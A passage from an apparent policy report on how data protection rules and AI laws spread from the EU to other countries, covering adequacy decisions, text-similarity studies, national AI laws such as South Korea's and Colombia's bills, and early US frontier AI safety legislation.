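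The influence of networks of officials and experts is harder to measure. The Japanese lawyer Masao Horibe sat on the expert group that drafted the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, which drew heavily on European principles. He later helped draft Japan's data protection law and chaired the country's first independent privacy regulator. He acknowledged that the law drew on European rules, but his career is only one example and does not show how often such contacts change a country's law.

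### How an adequacy decision works

An adequacy decision is the EU's formal finding that another country protects personal data well enough for companies to send data there freely. Schwartz describes the procedure and how Japan went through it.

1. EU law forbids companies to send personal data outside the EU unless the data will remain protected, and regulators can block transfers that break this rule.
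2. A government that wants free transfers negotiates with the European Commission, the EU's executive, and usually strengthens its own law. Japan amended its law in 2015, began talks in January 2017 and reached an agreement in principle in July 2018.
3. The Commission assesses the country's privacy law and how the country applies it, along with the rule of law, human rights and the independence of the regulator. In 2015 the EU's highest court ruled that protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own.
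4. The Commission publishes a draft decision, as it did for Japan in September 2018.
5. A board of the member states' privacy regulators gives its opinion, which for Japan came in December 2018. Representatives of the member governments must then approve the draft.
6. The commissioners adopt the decision, as they did for Japan in January 2019. Companies can then send data to the country as if it were inside the EU.
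7. The Commission reviews the decision periodically. For Japan it promised a review within two years and then one every four years.

The court can also strike a decision down. In 2015 it annulled Safe Harbor, which let about 4,500 American companies receive European data after promising to follow a set of privacy principles. The court objected partly to American security agencies' access to the data.

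A country without an adequacy decision can still receive data from the EU. Companies can sign standard contracts approved by the EU or, within a multinational group, adopt binding internal rules. Both options cost more and take more work than relying on an adequacy decision.

Few countries have obtained adequacy. In 2019 Schwartz listed twelve countries and territories, none in Africa or the Caribbean, plus a partial arrangement for the United States. South Korea has since obtained it, and the EU and Brazil recognised each other's laws in January 2026, according to Gen Temizer's *Two Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around the Globe* (2026). More than a hundred countries have a data protection law but neither adequacy nor EU membership.

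### Coercion, reward or negotiation

The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who developed the idea of the Brussels effect, attributes the EU's influence on privacy mainly to the size of its market. In her account, exporters adopt EU rules and then lobby for them at home.

Schwartz argues that this account does not fit Japan, where he finds no sign that exporters followed this sequence. Japan and the EU negotiated alongside a large trade agreement, and the result bound both sides, since each recognised the other's law as adequate. The EU was also flexible about the terms, letting Japan treat data about sexual orientation and trade union membership as sensitive only when the data came from the EU. The United States never applied for a general adequacy decision and instead negotiated special arrangements for companies that volunteered to follow the rules.

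An EU adequacy decision can involve both coercion and negotiation, because a government can be pressured into talks and still negotiate the terms. Free access to European data is a reward that the EU can withhold. Japan's special rules for European data are hard to explain without that incentive, because a government that adopted them purely on their merits would have given its own citizens the same protection.

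Schwartz's two cases are also unusually powerful countries. He argues that the EU has been flexible with the United States because the country is its largest trading partner. A small state has much less to bargain with, so it will probably have to meet more of the EU's standard terms or go without a decision.

*The EU's Digital Footprint* (Zhang, 2025) compares Japan with the much smaller Singapore. It divides data protection law into 28 kinds of provision and records when each country first adopted a European version.

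| Country | First period | Second period | Third period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 3 (by 2005) | 12 (by 2016) | 2 (by 2022) | 17 |
| Singapore | 4 (by 2002) | 3 (by 2013) | 2 (by 2022) | 9 |

Zhang attributes Japan's changes mainly to socialisation, meaning that long contact with European officials made European standards familiar. Her evidence includes OECD membership, joint declarations, regular summits and trade negotiations that covered data flows, though the negotiations could equally count as an incentive. Singapore's growing contacts with the EU did not lead it to adopt more European provisions, which suggests that contact alone does little.

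She attributes Singapore's changes mainly to competition. Hong Kong, a rival trading hub, had passed a privacy law in 1996. In 2002 a Singaporean advisory committee warned that the country's voluntary code did not address the EU's transfer rule and could put local businesses at a disadvantage. The committee wrote a new voluntary code, and in 2012 Singapore passed a law meant partly to make the country a "trusted business hub". Competition and EU pressure are hard to separate here, since part of the threat from Hong Kong's law was that it satisfied European rules.

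The timing test from the pension and trial-data cases gives a mixed result for Japan. Its main reform came two years before the adequacy talks, which suggests that Japan was not simply obeying the Commission. But trade talks with the EU had begun in 2013, and Zhang reports that Japan created its independent regulator partly to meet the adequacy criteria. Like countries applying to join the EU, Japan acted before the formal decision because it knew what the EU would want.

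Pressure is clearer among countries that want to join the EU. Albania's 2024 law states that it is aligned with the GDPR, and Georgia replaced its law while seeking candidate status. For countries further away, the motive is mostly inferred. CEPA thinks Kenya and Rwanda probably passed their laws to take part in the EU market, but gives no direct evidence.

AI safety rules would have to spread without this reward, because the EU's AI Act of 2024 has no equivalent of an adequacy decision. A small state that copies the Act does not gain easier access to European data or customers.

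### Comparing the texts

The wording of data protection laws can help show whether countries copied from Brussels or from each other, which adoption dates can't show. *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws* (McNicholas and Crum, 2024) compares the texts of 148 such laws using several measures of similarity. Its two main measures run from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with nothing in common.

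The Jaccard distance between texts *X* and *Y* is

1 − (phrases found in both *X* and *Y*) / (phrases found in either)

For example, if two laws contain 1,000 different phrases between them and share 250, the distance is 0.75. The cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, where each vector is a list of numbers recording the phrases used in one text.

McNicholas and Crum calibrated both measures on older texts with a known relationship.

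| Pair of texts | Jaccard distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Indian Companies Act 1956 and British Companies Act 1948 (known copying) | 0.541 | 0.147 |
| Singapore's 2001 corporate governance code and Britain's 2000 code (known influence) | 0.632 | 0.162 |
| US Copyright Act 1790 and Britain's Statute of Anne 1710 (known influence) | 0.768 | 0.420 |
| American and German tax provisions (unrelated) | 0.926 | 0.795 |
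| Average pair of data protection laws | 0.752 | 0.386 |

An average pair of data protection laws is therefore slightly more alike than the first American copyright act and its British forerunner. McNicholas and Crum also find that the laws are becoming more similar and that near-copies are more common than ever.

How common near-copies are depends heavily on the measure. The 148 laws form almost 11,000 pairs. About 14% of these (some 1,500) count as similar by Jaccard distance with a cut-off of 0.69, but only 1.4% (some 150) do by cosine distance with a cut-off of 0.2, so the cosine cut-off is evidently stricter. By cosine distance, near-copies were more common in a comparison group of 20 gaming compacts, which are agreements on gambling between American states and Native American tribes.

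#### Copying neighbours or copying Brussels

Similar laws tend to come from the same region. McNicholas and Crum conclude that this regional grouping is more common than direct copying of the 1995 directive or the GDPR. They give examples from the Caribbean and southern Africa.

The laws of Antigua and Barbuda and of Barbados allow an organisation to process personal data if it has one of several legal grounds, such as the person's consent. Both countries' laws also list administering justice and carrying out a function conferred by law. Zambia and Zimbabwe instead list the public interest. Laws also differ within each region. Zambia requires a formal risk assessment in three situations, including the systematic monitoring of public areas, while Zimbabwe does not require one.

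This is some of the best evidence in the cases so far that small states copy their peers. It does not show that they looked only at each other, because laws drawn from a shared source would also be similar. Britain's Data Protection Act 1998 also listed the administration of justice and functions conferred by law, so two former British colonies could each have taken those grounds from the British Act. A regional model law would have the same effect. Tracing unusual phrases and errors from one law to the next, as Sharman did with Venezuela's blacklist, would help show who copied whom.

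#### Emulation or learning

McNicholas and Crum also conclude that emulation drives many new adoptions more than learning does. They define imitation as copying a law without waiting to see its results, and use the timing of adoptions to detect it. The four most similar pairs of data protection laws were on average only 3.5 years apart. The equivalent gap was more than eight years for gaming compacts and at least 28 for bills of rights. Long pauses in adoption made up 13.5% of the period for data protection laws, compared with about 76% for gaming compacts.

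Four pairs out of almost 11,000 are a small basis for a conclusion about motives. The evidence makes slow, careful learning less likely, because a law passed three years earlier has had little time to produce results, especially if its regulator opened late. But quick copying does not establish that governments wanted approval. A government under EU pressure would also copy quickly, as would one with few legal drafters and a tight deadline. The finding suggests that many governments did not wait for evidence, whatever their reason.

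### After the first law

A country that copies a law has to decide what to do when the original changes. *Dynamic Diffusion* (Bradford, Chilton and Linos, 2022) studies this using antitrust laws, which restrain monopolies and cartels. Its data cover 126 countries and run to 2010. For each country outside the EU, it measures the share of 36 core provisions that matched EU law, first when the country adopted its law (or in 1958, if that was later) and again in 2010. Iceland, for example, matched on 21 provisions in 1993 and on 32 in 2010.

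They sorted the countries into three groups:

- 47% converged, meaning that they revised their laws and kept or increased their agreement with the EU.
- 28% customised, moving away from the EU model. They included Australia, Brazil and South Africa.
- 25% stagnated, leaving the law unchanged. Most were African countries with limited administrative capacity.

Richer countries and those nearer to the EU converged more. Bradford and colleagues compare this to the gravity model of trade, in which countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart. In their fullest model, agreement with the EU was 0.09 higher, or about three of the 36 provisions, at the 90th percentile of the economic measure than at the 10th. That difference is modest, and a correlation with wealth can't show whether staff, trade or something else produced it.

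They suggest two reasons why some laws stagnate. The government may have lacked the means or the intention to apply the law from the start, or an outside power may have imposed it, so that nobody at home had a stake in keeping it up to date. A working regulator has such a stake, because its officials gain expertise and status from dealing with foreign counterparts.

Bradford and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to privacy law, but they did not test this. Many data protection laws do seem to get revised. Greenleaf, in *Global data privacy laws 2025*, concluded for the first time that revisions had become more important than new countries' first laws. Malaysia, for example, introduced a 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches, and Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey describe its changes as aligning with the GDPR. Argentina, by contrast, passed its law in 2000 and won adequacy in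 2003, but a 2022 draft update had still not become law when CEPA compiled its notes.

EU data protection law may soon change again, since the European Commission has proposed significant amendments to the GDPR. Countries that copied the 2016 text would then have to choose between following the EU, keeping the old rules and writing their own.

### Laws without regulators

Data protection laws can look complete even when nobody is able to enforce them. The table shows the dates of some laws and what followed, based on CEPA's country notes from 2025.

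| Country | Law | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Signed in 2013 | Fully enforceable in June 2021 |
| Brazil | Passed in 2018 | Fully enforceable in 2021 |
| Egypt | In place since 2020 | No regulator |
| Zambia | Passed in 2021 | No independent regulator |
| Indonesia | Passed in 2022 | Regulator due in 2024 but still missing in mid-2025 |

A yearly adoption model would count South Africa as an adopter in 2013, although companies there did not face the full law until 2021. According to Simpson, Indonesia and Ecuador have since introduced agencies to enforce their laws.

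Zambia's data protection law copies the GDPR selectively. Its three triggers for a risk assessment closely follow the GDPR's, but CEPA describes the law as weak in practice because it lacks fines, other enforcement mechanisms and an independent regulator. Such a regulator would have cost money and been able to challenge ministries. CEPA also reports that a lack of clear penalties has held back Uganda's regulator. Greenleaf has called CEPA's map "just ignorant" for leaving out many African and Latin American countries with data protection laws, so these examples show that weak enforcement occurs but not how common it is.

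A law that closely copies the GDPR may still be weakly enforced. *A regulatory clustering of privacy laws*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, found that among the countries it compared, Ghana and Brazil had the laws closest to the GDPR and the least intense enforcement. It suggests that a system transplanted from abroad is hard to apply. Brazil's law was also new, which may explain part of the result. In 2026, the EU nevertheless found Brazil's protection essentially equivalent to its own, so either enforcement had improved or the Commission gave more weight to the law's text than to its enforcement.

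Weak enforcement occurs in rich countries too, and it can improve. In 2014 Greenleaf dismissed Japan's privacy law as "ritual observances" with little evidence of results. Within five years Japan had an independent regulator with stronger powers and an adequacy decision from the EU. Japan had a large trade agreement to gain and a capable civil service, and Zambia had neither advantage to the same degree.

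The year a regulator opens is a generous measure of enforcement, because an office can exist for years without the staff to investigate anyone. Its budget and the date of its first fine would be better measures. Some governments are still drafting laws without an independent regulator. Cambodia's 2025 draft provides for none and leaves much of its content to dozens of later ministerial orders. Greenleaf wrote that it may be better than nothing, "but maybe not if there is no enforcement".

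## National AI laws outside the European Union

Smaller states have begun to write laws that resemble the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, even though the Act offers no equivalent of a data adequacy decision. Of the nine countries compared below, six had passed a general AI law by the end of 2025, and the other three were debating bills in mid-2026. Most of the nine follow the EU in sorting AI systems by risk, but few come close to matching its fines or its duties for the most capable models.

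### What the EU AI Act contains

The Act regulates most AI systems according to their use. It bans a few uses, such as subliminal manipulation and scoring citizens on their behaviour. It allows high-risk uses under heavier duties, and lists the areas they fall in, including hiring, education, policing, border control and the courts. Companies that provide high-risk systems must manage their risks, document them and make human oversight possible, and they mostly certify their own compliance. For other systems the main duty is disclosure. For example, a chatbot's users must be told that they are not talking to a person.

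After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, EU legislators added duties for general-purpose models, which companies can build into many products. Every provider of such a model must document it. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks and track serious incidents. Fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of annual turnover. Lozano (2026) reports in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley para la Inteligencia* that the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028.

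### Six laws and three bills

The table lists features that resemble those of the EU Act, but resemblance does not prove that drafters copied them. The table does not cover every AI law outside the EU. Its entries for Brazil and Chile describe the situation as of June 2026, when the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* surveyed Latin America.

| Country | Status | Similar to the EU Act | Missing or weaker | Main drafters |
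|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Law passed in July 2023, detailed regulation in September 2025 | Risk levels; hiring and dismissal count as high risk | Compute-based duties | Congress, then the prime minister's office |
| South Korea | Passed in December 2024, in force since January 2026 | Duties for sensitive uses; labels on AI content; a compute-based duty | Prohibited uses; large fines | National Assembly, merging 19 bills |
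| El Salvador | Passed in February 2025 | Little; the law mainly promotes AI | Risk levels; prohibited uses | Government |
| Japan | Passed in May 2025 | Little; the law mainly promotes AI | Risk levels; prohibited uses; fines | Cabinet Office |
| Kazakhstan | Signed in November 2025, in force since January 2026 | Risk levels; prohibited uses; labels on AI content | Compute-based duties | Members of the lower house |
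| Vietnam | Passed in December 2025, in force since March 2026 | Risk levels; duties for high-risk systems; labels on AI content | Compute-based duties | Ministry of Science and Technology |
| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in December 2024; not yet law | Risk levels; prohibited uses | Little; the bill strengthens individual rights | Jurists appointed by the Senate |
| Chile | Government bill of May 2024; still before Congress | Risk levels; duties for high-risk systems | Compute-based duties | Government |
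| Colombia | Two bills lapsed; a third, Bill 025, pending in October 2026 | Risk levels; impact assessments; human oversight | Specialised regulators | Science ministry, then legislators of the former ruling party |

Peru passed its AI law before the EU had finished its own. The European Commission had published its proposal in April 2021, so foreign drafters had three years to borrow from it before the AI Act became law. Japan had likewise drawn on a draft of the GDPR.

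The resemblance to European regulation is strongest in Latin America. Jose Luis Ambrosy, a Santiago lawyer quoted by the International Bar Association, describes the regional agenda as a "horizontal, risk-based framework inspired by Europe". His colleague Patricia Silberman points out that the region's data protection and cybersecurity rules already look more European than American. Lawyers used to European-style statutes may find another one easier to draft, whatever they think of its merits.

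South Korea and Japan, the two Asian democracies in the table, borrowed less. Almada notes in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (2025) that South Korea's law and Japan's bill focused on innovation and avoided the stricter duties in parts of the EU Act, although commentators sometimes describe both as influenced by it. The claim of EU influence fits South Korea better than Japan. Japan's law sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and lets the government investigate harmful uses and give guidance, but it contains no fines.

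### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law is the most useful comparison because the country has a large AI industry and a civil service that can administer a complicated law. If South Korea leaves out part of the EU model, a lack of staff probably isn't the reason.

The law creates a category of "high-impact" AI for systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas. These areas include health care, energy, drinking water, hiring, loan decisions and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations, and they overlap heavily with the EU's high-risk list. Companies offering high-impact systems must have a risk management plan, explain the system's results as far as technically possible, protect users, keep documents and provide human supervision. Companies offering generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, must tell users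 that they are using AI and label the output. A separate safety duty covers models trained with very large amounts of computation.

South Korea's National Assembly left out the EU's list of banned uses. It also set the maximum fine at 30 million won, or about $20,000, while a company in the EU could owe €15 million, several hundred times as much. Before the law took effect, the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. Much of the rest of the law is industrial policy, with support for research, data centres, training data and small companies.

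Large foreign AI companies must appoint a representative in South Korea. This gives officials somebody to question and fine when the developer has no local office. A $20,000 fine will not deter a large American developer by itself, but the representative would already be in place if the National Assembly later raised the penalty.

South Korea's AI law is hard to attribute to just one of the ways regulation spreads between countries. Its categories closely resemble those in the EU's AI Act, so the drafters had probably studied the European text. They could not have learned from the EU Act's results, because its main duties were not yet in force. The South Korean law's low fines and support for industry suggest that the Assembly was also thinking about competition, since strict duties might have held back South Korean companies trying to catch up with American and Chinese ones.

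### Colombia's three bills

Colombia has fewer resources than South Korea and has stayed closer to the EU's structure, but it has not yet passed an AI law. Its technology and science ministers showed legislators a draft in March 2025. In their announcement, the two ministries argued that Colombia could not fall short of what was being established internationally on AI (MinTIC y MinCiencias, 2025). When the ministers filed the bill that May, *Para regular y desarrollar la tecnología en el país* (Gobierno de Colombia, 2025) gave regional leadership as an aim, much as Rwandan officials had done with plastic bags.

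According to Análisis Urbano, a Colombian news site, the bill incorporated standards from the OECD, UNESCO and the EU, and from Brazil, Argentina and Chile. None of the three Latin American countries had a general AI law in force, so Colombia could copy their drafts but had no results to learn from. This looks like emulation, partly of peers. But Brazil's and Chile's bills follow the EU, so some of what Colombia took from them probably originated there.

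Colombia's May 2025 bill lapsed within weeks. The science ministry then filed Bill 043, which merged more than thirteen proposals, and President Gustavo Petro asked Congress to treat it as urgent. A joint working group of the two chambers met at least three times, and a favourable committee report followed in December 2025. But Bill 043 died on 19 June 2026 without a vote, because Colombian law shelves bills that Congress does not pass within two legislative years, as Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos* explains.

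The technology industry's trade association had asked Congress to drop the bill. Lozano reports its argument that 91.8% of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and only 2.4% of those use AI. The figures are an odd reason to shelve an AI law, since companies that don't use AI would have few duties under it. But they suggest that most of the AI that matters in Colombia comes from larger or foreign companies.

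Legislators from Petro's party, the Historic Pact, introduced Bill 025 in the House of Representatives shortly before his government left office. Adolfo Gómez, a lawyer quoted in Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026), says the bill largely repeats Bill 043, with some changes to the principles on local knowledge and free competition.

#### The criticism

Arias Rivera (2026), in *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act*, accepts that Colombia needs rules but calls Bill 025 "regulatory mimicry". The EU Act relies on national authorities with money and technical staff, which a country does not gain by copying the text. Bill 025 requires impact assessments and oversight, but Arias Rivera finds it unclear who would do the work and with what resources.

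He also objects to who would bear the duties. A small Colombian company may build its service on a foreign model without access to the training data, the design or the developer's tests. If the law requires that company to assess the model, the company can't comply, and Colombia may be unable to enforce the law against the foreign developer, which could. The EU Act partly handles this by making the provider of a high-risk system responsible for documentation and the user responsible mainly for oversight, but this works only if the regulator can enforce the rules against the provider.

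His third objection is constitutional. The bill makes the science ministry the national AI authority and lets it update the list of high-risk uses after public consultation. The ministry could therefore decide which systems are subject to heavy duties. Arias Rivera wants the legislature to set clearer criteria, and he wants effective review of the ministry's decisions.

#### The sponsors' case

The sponsors had made their case a year earlier for Bill 043, and much of it still applies because Bill 025 repeats most of that text. In *ABC del Proyecto de Ley* (2025), the science ministry, MinCiencias, explained that existing bodies, including the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, would supervise AI, so the country would need no new structures. Officials would advise and warn companies before punishing them, and would reserve fines, suspensions and closures for serious harm, repeat offences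 or intent. A company's duties would depend on its role and on the system's risk. Companies could try out high-risk systems in a "sandbox", a supervised test that follows a plan approved by a technical committee.

Giving the task to the Superintendence, which already enforces consumer and data protection law, is a reasonable way to limit costs, and starting with guidance suits a regulator that is still learning. It does less to address the lack of expertise, because the agency still needs people who can judge an impact assessment. The ministry's division of duties by role also assumes that Colombia can make foreign developers meet theirs. South Korea addresses that problem more directly by requiring a local representative.

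Accounts differ on whether Bill 043 would have banned the AI systems in its top risk tier. The ministry said these systems would be subject to prior review but not prohibited in advance. Revista Raya, writing after the bill lapsed, says they would have been banned with few exceptions, and lists hidden manipulation, social scoring and live facial recognition in public places. If the ministry's summary is right, the bill was milder than the EU Act on prohibitions, the part of the Act that is easiest to copy.

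Bill 025 may not pass either. President Abelardo de la Espriella took office in August 2026, and Lorenzo Villegas-Carrasquilla, another lawyer quoted by Semana, expects the new government not to back the bill as it stands. A yearly adoption model would record a zero for Colombia in 2025 and another in 2026 if no law passes by the end of the year. Those zeros would not show that there were three attempts to adopt much the same text, or that the delay so far has come from a crowded legislature and business opposition rather than doubts about the European model.

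### National strategies and the African Union's template

AI strategies, which set out a government's goals but bind no one, have spread much further than AI statutes. Forty-nine countries had a strategy by the end of 2020, and 95 had one by the end of 2025. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) compares 74 national strategies with one another and with three regional ones, from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. Faveri and Bhasin read each document and recorded which of the goals, approaches and principles in their codebook it contained.

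| Element | Strategies containing it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Supporting national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Fewer than 30 strategies focused on laws and regulation. Governments therefore agree most on what is politically easiest, such as promising ethical AI without deciding which uses to restrict.

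Governments might have chosen the elements at the top of the table without copying each other. Almost any ministry asked for an AI strategy would propose research funding, for example. Faveri and Bhasin call the convergence a structured process that accelerated after 2020, but they did not test what caused it. They also counted how often each element appeared each year without adjusting for the number of strategies, which ranged from three in 2017 to eighteen in 2019. They acknowledge this problem and say percentages would have been unreliable with so few documents.

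African strategies were the closest to their regional model. Only two goals in the national documents were missing from the African Union's strategy, and Kenya's ambition to become the continent's leading AI hub is similar to the African Union's priorities. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little capacity of their own used the regional strategy as a blueprint. EU members, which are subject to a binding EU AI law, followed the EU closely on economic aims and regulation but less closely on diversity and inclusion. The Nordic and Baltic countries shared broad values but often differed on the rest.

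If the African Union's AI strategy served as a blueprint for national ones, members would be copying it for convenience or standing, without pressure from a great power, because the Union can't fine them for ignoring it. But this explanation doesn't fit Mauritius and Rwanda, which published their strategies before the Union adopted its own in 2024. Any match with those two strategies must come from the Union borrowing from its members, or from both using the same outside advice. A broad regional document will also contain most national goals whether or not anyone copied it. Comparing the wording of strategies published before and after 2024 would help settle the question.

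Most members of the African Union have not ratified its data protection treaty, the Malabo Convention. This suggests that a shared AI strategy may not lead to shared law.

### Brussels effect or mutual adjustment

When EU governments adopted the AI Act, their Council declared that it "can set a global standard for AI regulation". Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that this expectation rests on a misreading of both the technology and the law. Crum prefers Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, in which several governments face the same problem and none knows the best solution. Each keeps its own rules while watching the others and borrowing what seems to work. The EU would be one participant among many and would borrow too.

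A *de facto* Brussels effect requires a product that is hard to split by market, such as a global internet platform. Crum thinks most AI applications are easy to split, since a software company can swap one model for another and a carmaker can sell different systems in different countries. Also, many large customers are governments, which can write their own requirements into contracts.

Apart from its bans, its register of systems and its disclosure duties, the EU's AI Act mostly prescribes procedures and leaves the standards to be set later. It also combines two systems of supervision, with national authorities overseeing high-risk uses and the Commission's AI Office overseeing general-purpose models. Crum doubts that anyone will copy the whole arrangement, though he expects the bans to spread.

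South Korea fits Crum's account well, since its drafters kept some of the EU's categories, dropped the bans and added industrial policy. Drafters in Kazakhstan and Brazil did borrow bans. Colombia fits less well, because its legislators have repeatedly proposed something close to the EU's whole structure for high-risk systems. Most of the nine countries borrowed selectively, as Crum would predict, but a weak Brussels effect would also produce selective borrowing from a single leader.

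Telling the two apart requires evidence of outside influence on the EU, and there is a little. Almada notes that the EU used the OECD's definition of an AI system in the Act, and Crum notes that the European bodies writing the Act's technical standards work closely with their counterparts abroad. In neither case did the EU change a rule because a smaller state had tried something better.

### Copying the Act's weaknesses

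Other scholars worry more that countries will copy the Act too faithfully. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) explain that the EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act largely on its power over the single market and wrote it as a product safety law. Product safety law treats risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works for a faulty toy, but works badly for harms to rights that are hard to measure, or for practices that do little damage each time but a great deal in total.

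The Act also leaves providers and private standards bodies to turn abstract requirements into software. Almada and Radu fear that companies will treat the technical standard as sufficient and neglect whatever it leaves out. A country that copies the Act would copy these weaknesses too, even though most national parliaments can legislate on rights directly and don't need the EU's workaround.

Almada and Radu think this outcome is less likely when countries copy the EU's law than when companies apply EU standards worldwide, because countries are free to add protections. Brazil's bill supports that view, since it takes the EU framework and strengthens its rights provisions. But Almada and Radu also expect some legislatures without technical staff to rely on the EU to work through the difficult questions.

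Almada's later article predicts the opposite effect from the same shortage. Countries without technical and legal expertise may be unable to apply the Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, which could stop them from copying it at all. The two predictions are compatible if they describe different stages, since a shortage of experts can make it tempting to copy a bill and hard to enforce the resulting law. The shortage encouraged copying in the Latin American pension reforms and several data protection laws. In Zambia, it both encouraged copying and made the resulting data law hard to enforce.

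### The 2022 forecast and what companies did

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung made the best-known forecast, in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They argued that both forms of the Brussels effect were likely for parts of the EU's AI rules, meaning that some companies would apply those parts abroad and some governments would copy them. Crum calls them particularly confident about the Act's influence. They wrote before ChatGPT was released and before the EU had added most of its duties for general-purpose models.

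The forecast has been fairly accurate about the parts of legislation that cover risk levels and high-risk uses. Drafters in Latin America, Kazakhstan and Vietnam have used categories similar to the EU's. It has been less accurate about how strict the laws would be, as the South Korean and Japanese laws show. Copying also did not need the lobbying by exporters that Anu Bradford emphasised. Colombia's technology companies lobbied against the country's bill.

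The forecast about companies is harder to judge. Almada and Radu tested the Act against Bradford's five conditions: a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, a target that cannot easily escape them, and a product that is costly to split by market. General-purpose models with systemic risk fit these conditions well. The EU's rules for them were stricter than most others in early 2024, a compute threshold makes it hard for a developer to argue that its model is exempt, and few companies can afford separate versions of a very large model. Banned uses fit worst, because a company can keep selling a prohibited system elsewhere.

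This partly resolves the disagreement with Crum. He is mainly describing applications, which companies can tailor cheaply, while Almada and Radu's strongest case concerns the underlying models. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it in Europe has also tested it, at no extra cost, for Peru and any other country where it releases the same model.

But a developer can also split the market by withholding a model from part of it. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.2, a family of publicly downloadable models, did not grant people and companies based in the EU rights to the versions that handle images. Meta blamed uncertainty over European data protection rules, so this was not a response to the AI Act, but it shows that developers can divide the market for a large model more easily than the theory assumes.

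These arguments are all about incentives. Finding evidence of the effect itself would require comparing what a company does for users inside and outside the EU, as researchers did with American privacy policies. It would be unwise to assume that AI companies will treat users elsewhere more generously than those American services did, except where the work done for Europe automatically covers everyone, as with testing.

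### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Countries can also adopt AI rules by joining a treaty. The Council of Europe adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. The Council's 46 members negotiated the treaty with the EU and with observers including Argentina, Canada, Costa Rica, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay, so several smaller states outside Europe took part.

The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU signed that day. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in the first half of 2025. The convention enters into force three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. Signing commits a government to little, and ratification may be slow, as it was for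 the Council's cloning protocol.

The convention sets principles for all the AI activities it covers, such as equality, privacy, accountability and human dignity, and calls on governments to manage risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The AI Act instead identifies risky systems and applies duties to them. Governments can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or deal with those companies through other measures.

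In November 2022 the EU's member governments authorised the Commission to negotiate the convention for them. According to Almada and Radu, the draft instructions called for a risk-based convention fully compatible with the AI Act. Almada and Radu saw this as a loss, because a treaty centred on rights could have made up for what the Act, as a product safety law, leaves out. A small state would find the convention easier to copy than the Act, since it has no technical annexes and requires no market surveillance system. But each government would still have to decide what its companies must do.

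### How much concerns frontier models

Very little of the regulation that has spread deals with severe harm from frontier models. Of the six laws in force, only South Korea's bases a safety duty on the amount of computation used in training. El Salvador's and Japan's laws mainly promote AI, and the others focus on uses of AI that citizens encounter in daily life. Peru's high-risk category covers hiring and dismissal, and Colombia's second bill listed recruitment, state benefits, predictions of reoffending and police investigations.

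The EU Act encourages this emphasis. Crum counts 44 of its 113 articles on high-risk systems, and only six make up the chapter on general-purpose models. A legislature that copies the best-known part of the Act will therefore adopt the risk levels and may leave out the duties to test powerful models and report serious incidents. The convention, too, is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no compute threshold. Faveri and Bhasin did not look for safety frameworks in national strategies, but suggest that future studies do so.

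Small states also have a practical reason to start by regulating everyday uses of AI, since they can enforce those rules without foreign help. For example, a labour inspector in Lima can visit an employer that screens job applicants with AI.

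## Safety duties for developers of the most capable models

Legal duties aimed at severe harm from frontier models have spread quickly among a few American states but hardly at all among countries. The governors of California, New York and Illinois signed such laws between September 2025 and July 2026. Among smaller countries, only South Korea appears to have a comparable duty in force. The American laws share many exact figures, which makes it easier to trace who copied whom than it was for cloning bans or data protection laws.

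### From a presidential order to state laws

The first widely copied threshold came from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to notify the federal government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then California's legislators had used the same threshold in a bill.

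At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they judged unacceptable. Nobody can enforce these promises. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites a watchdog that graded how well companies kept them. Anthropic got a B−, and the other leading developers got a C or worse.

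California's S.B. 1047 would have made such promises binding and gone well beyond them. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year, and operators of large computing clusters would have had to verify their customers' identities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that smaller models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered.

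A year later Newsom signed S.B. 53, a lighter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

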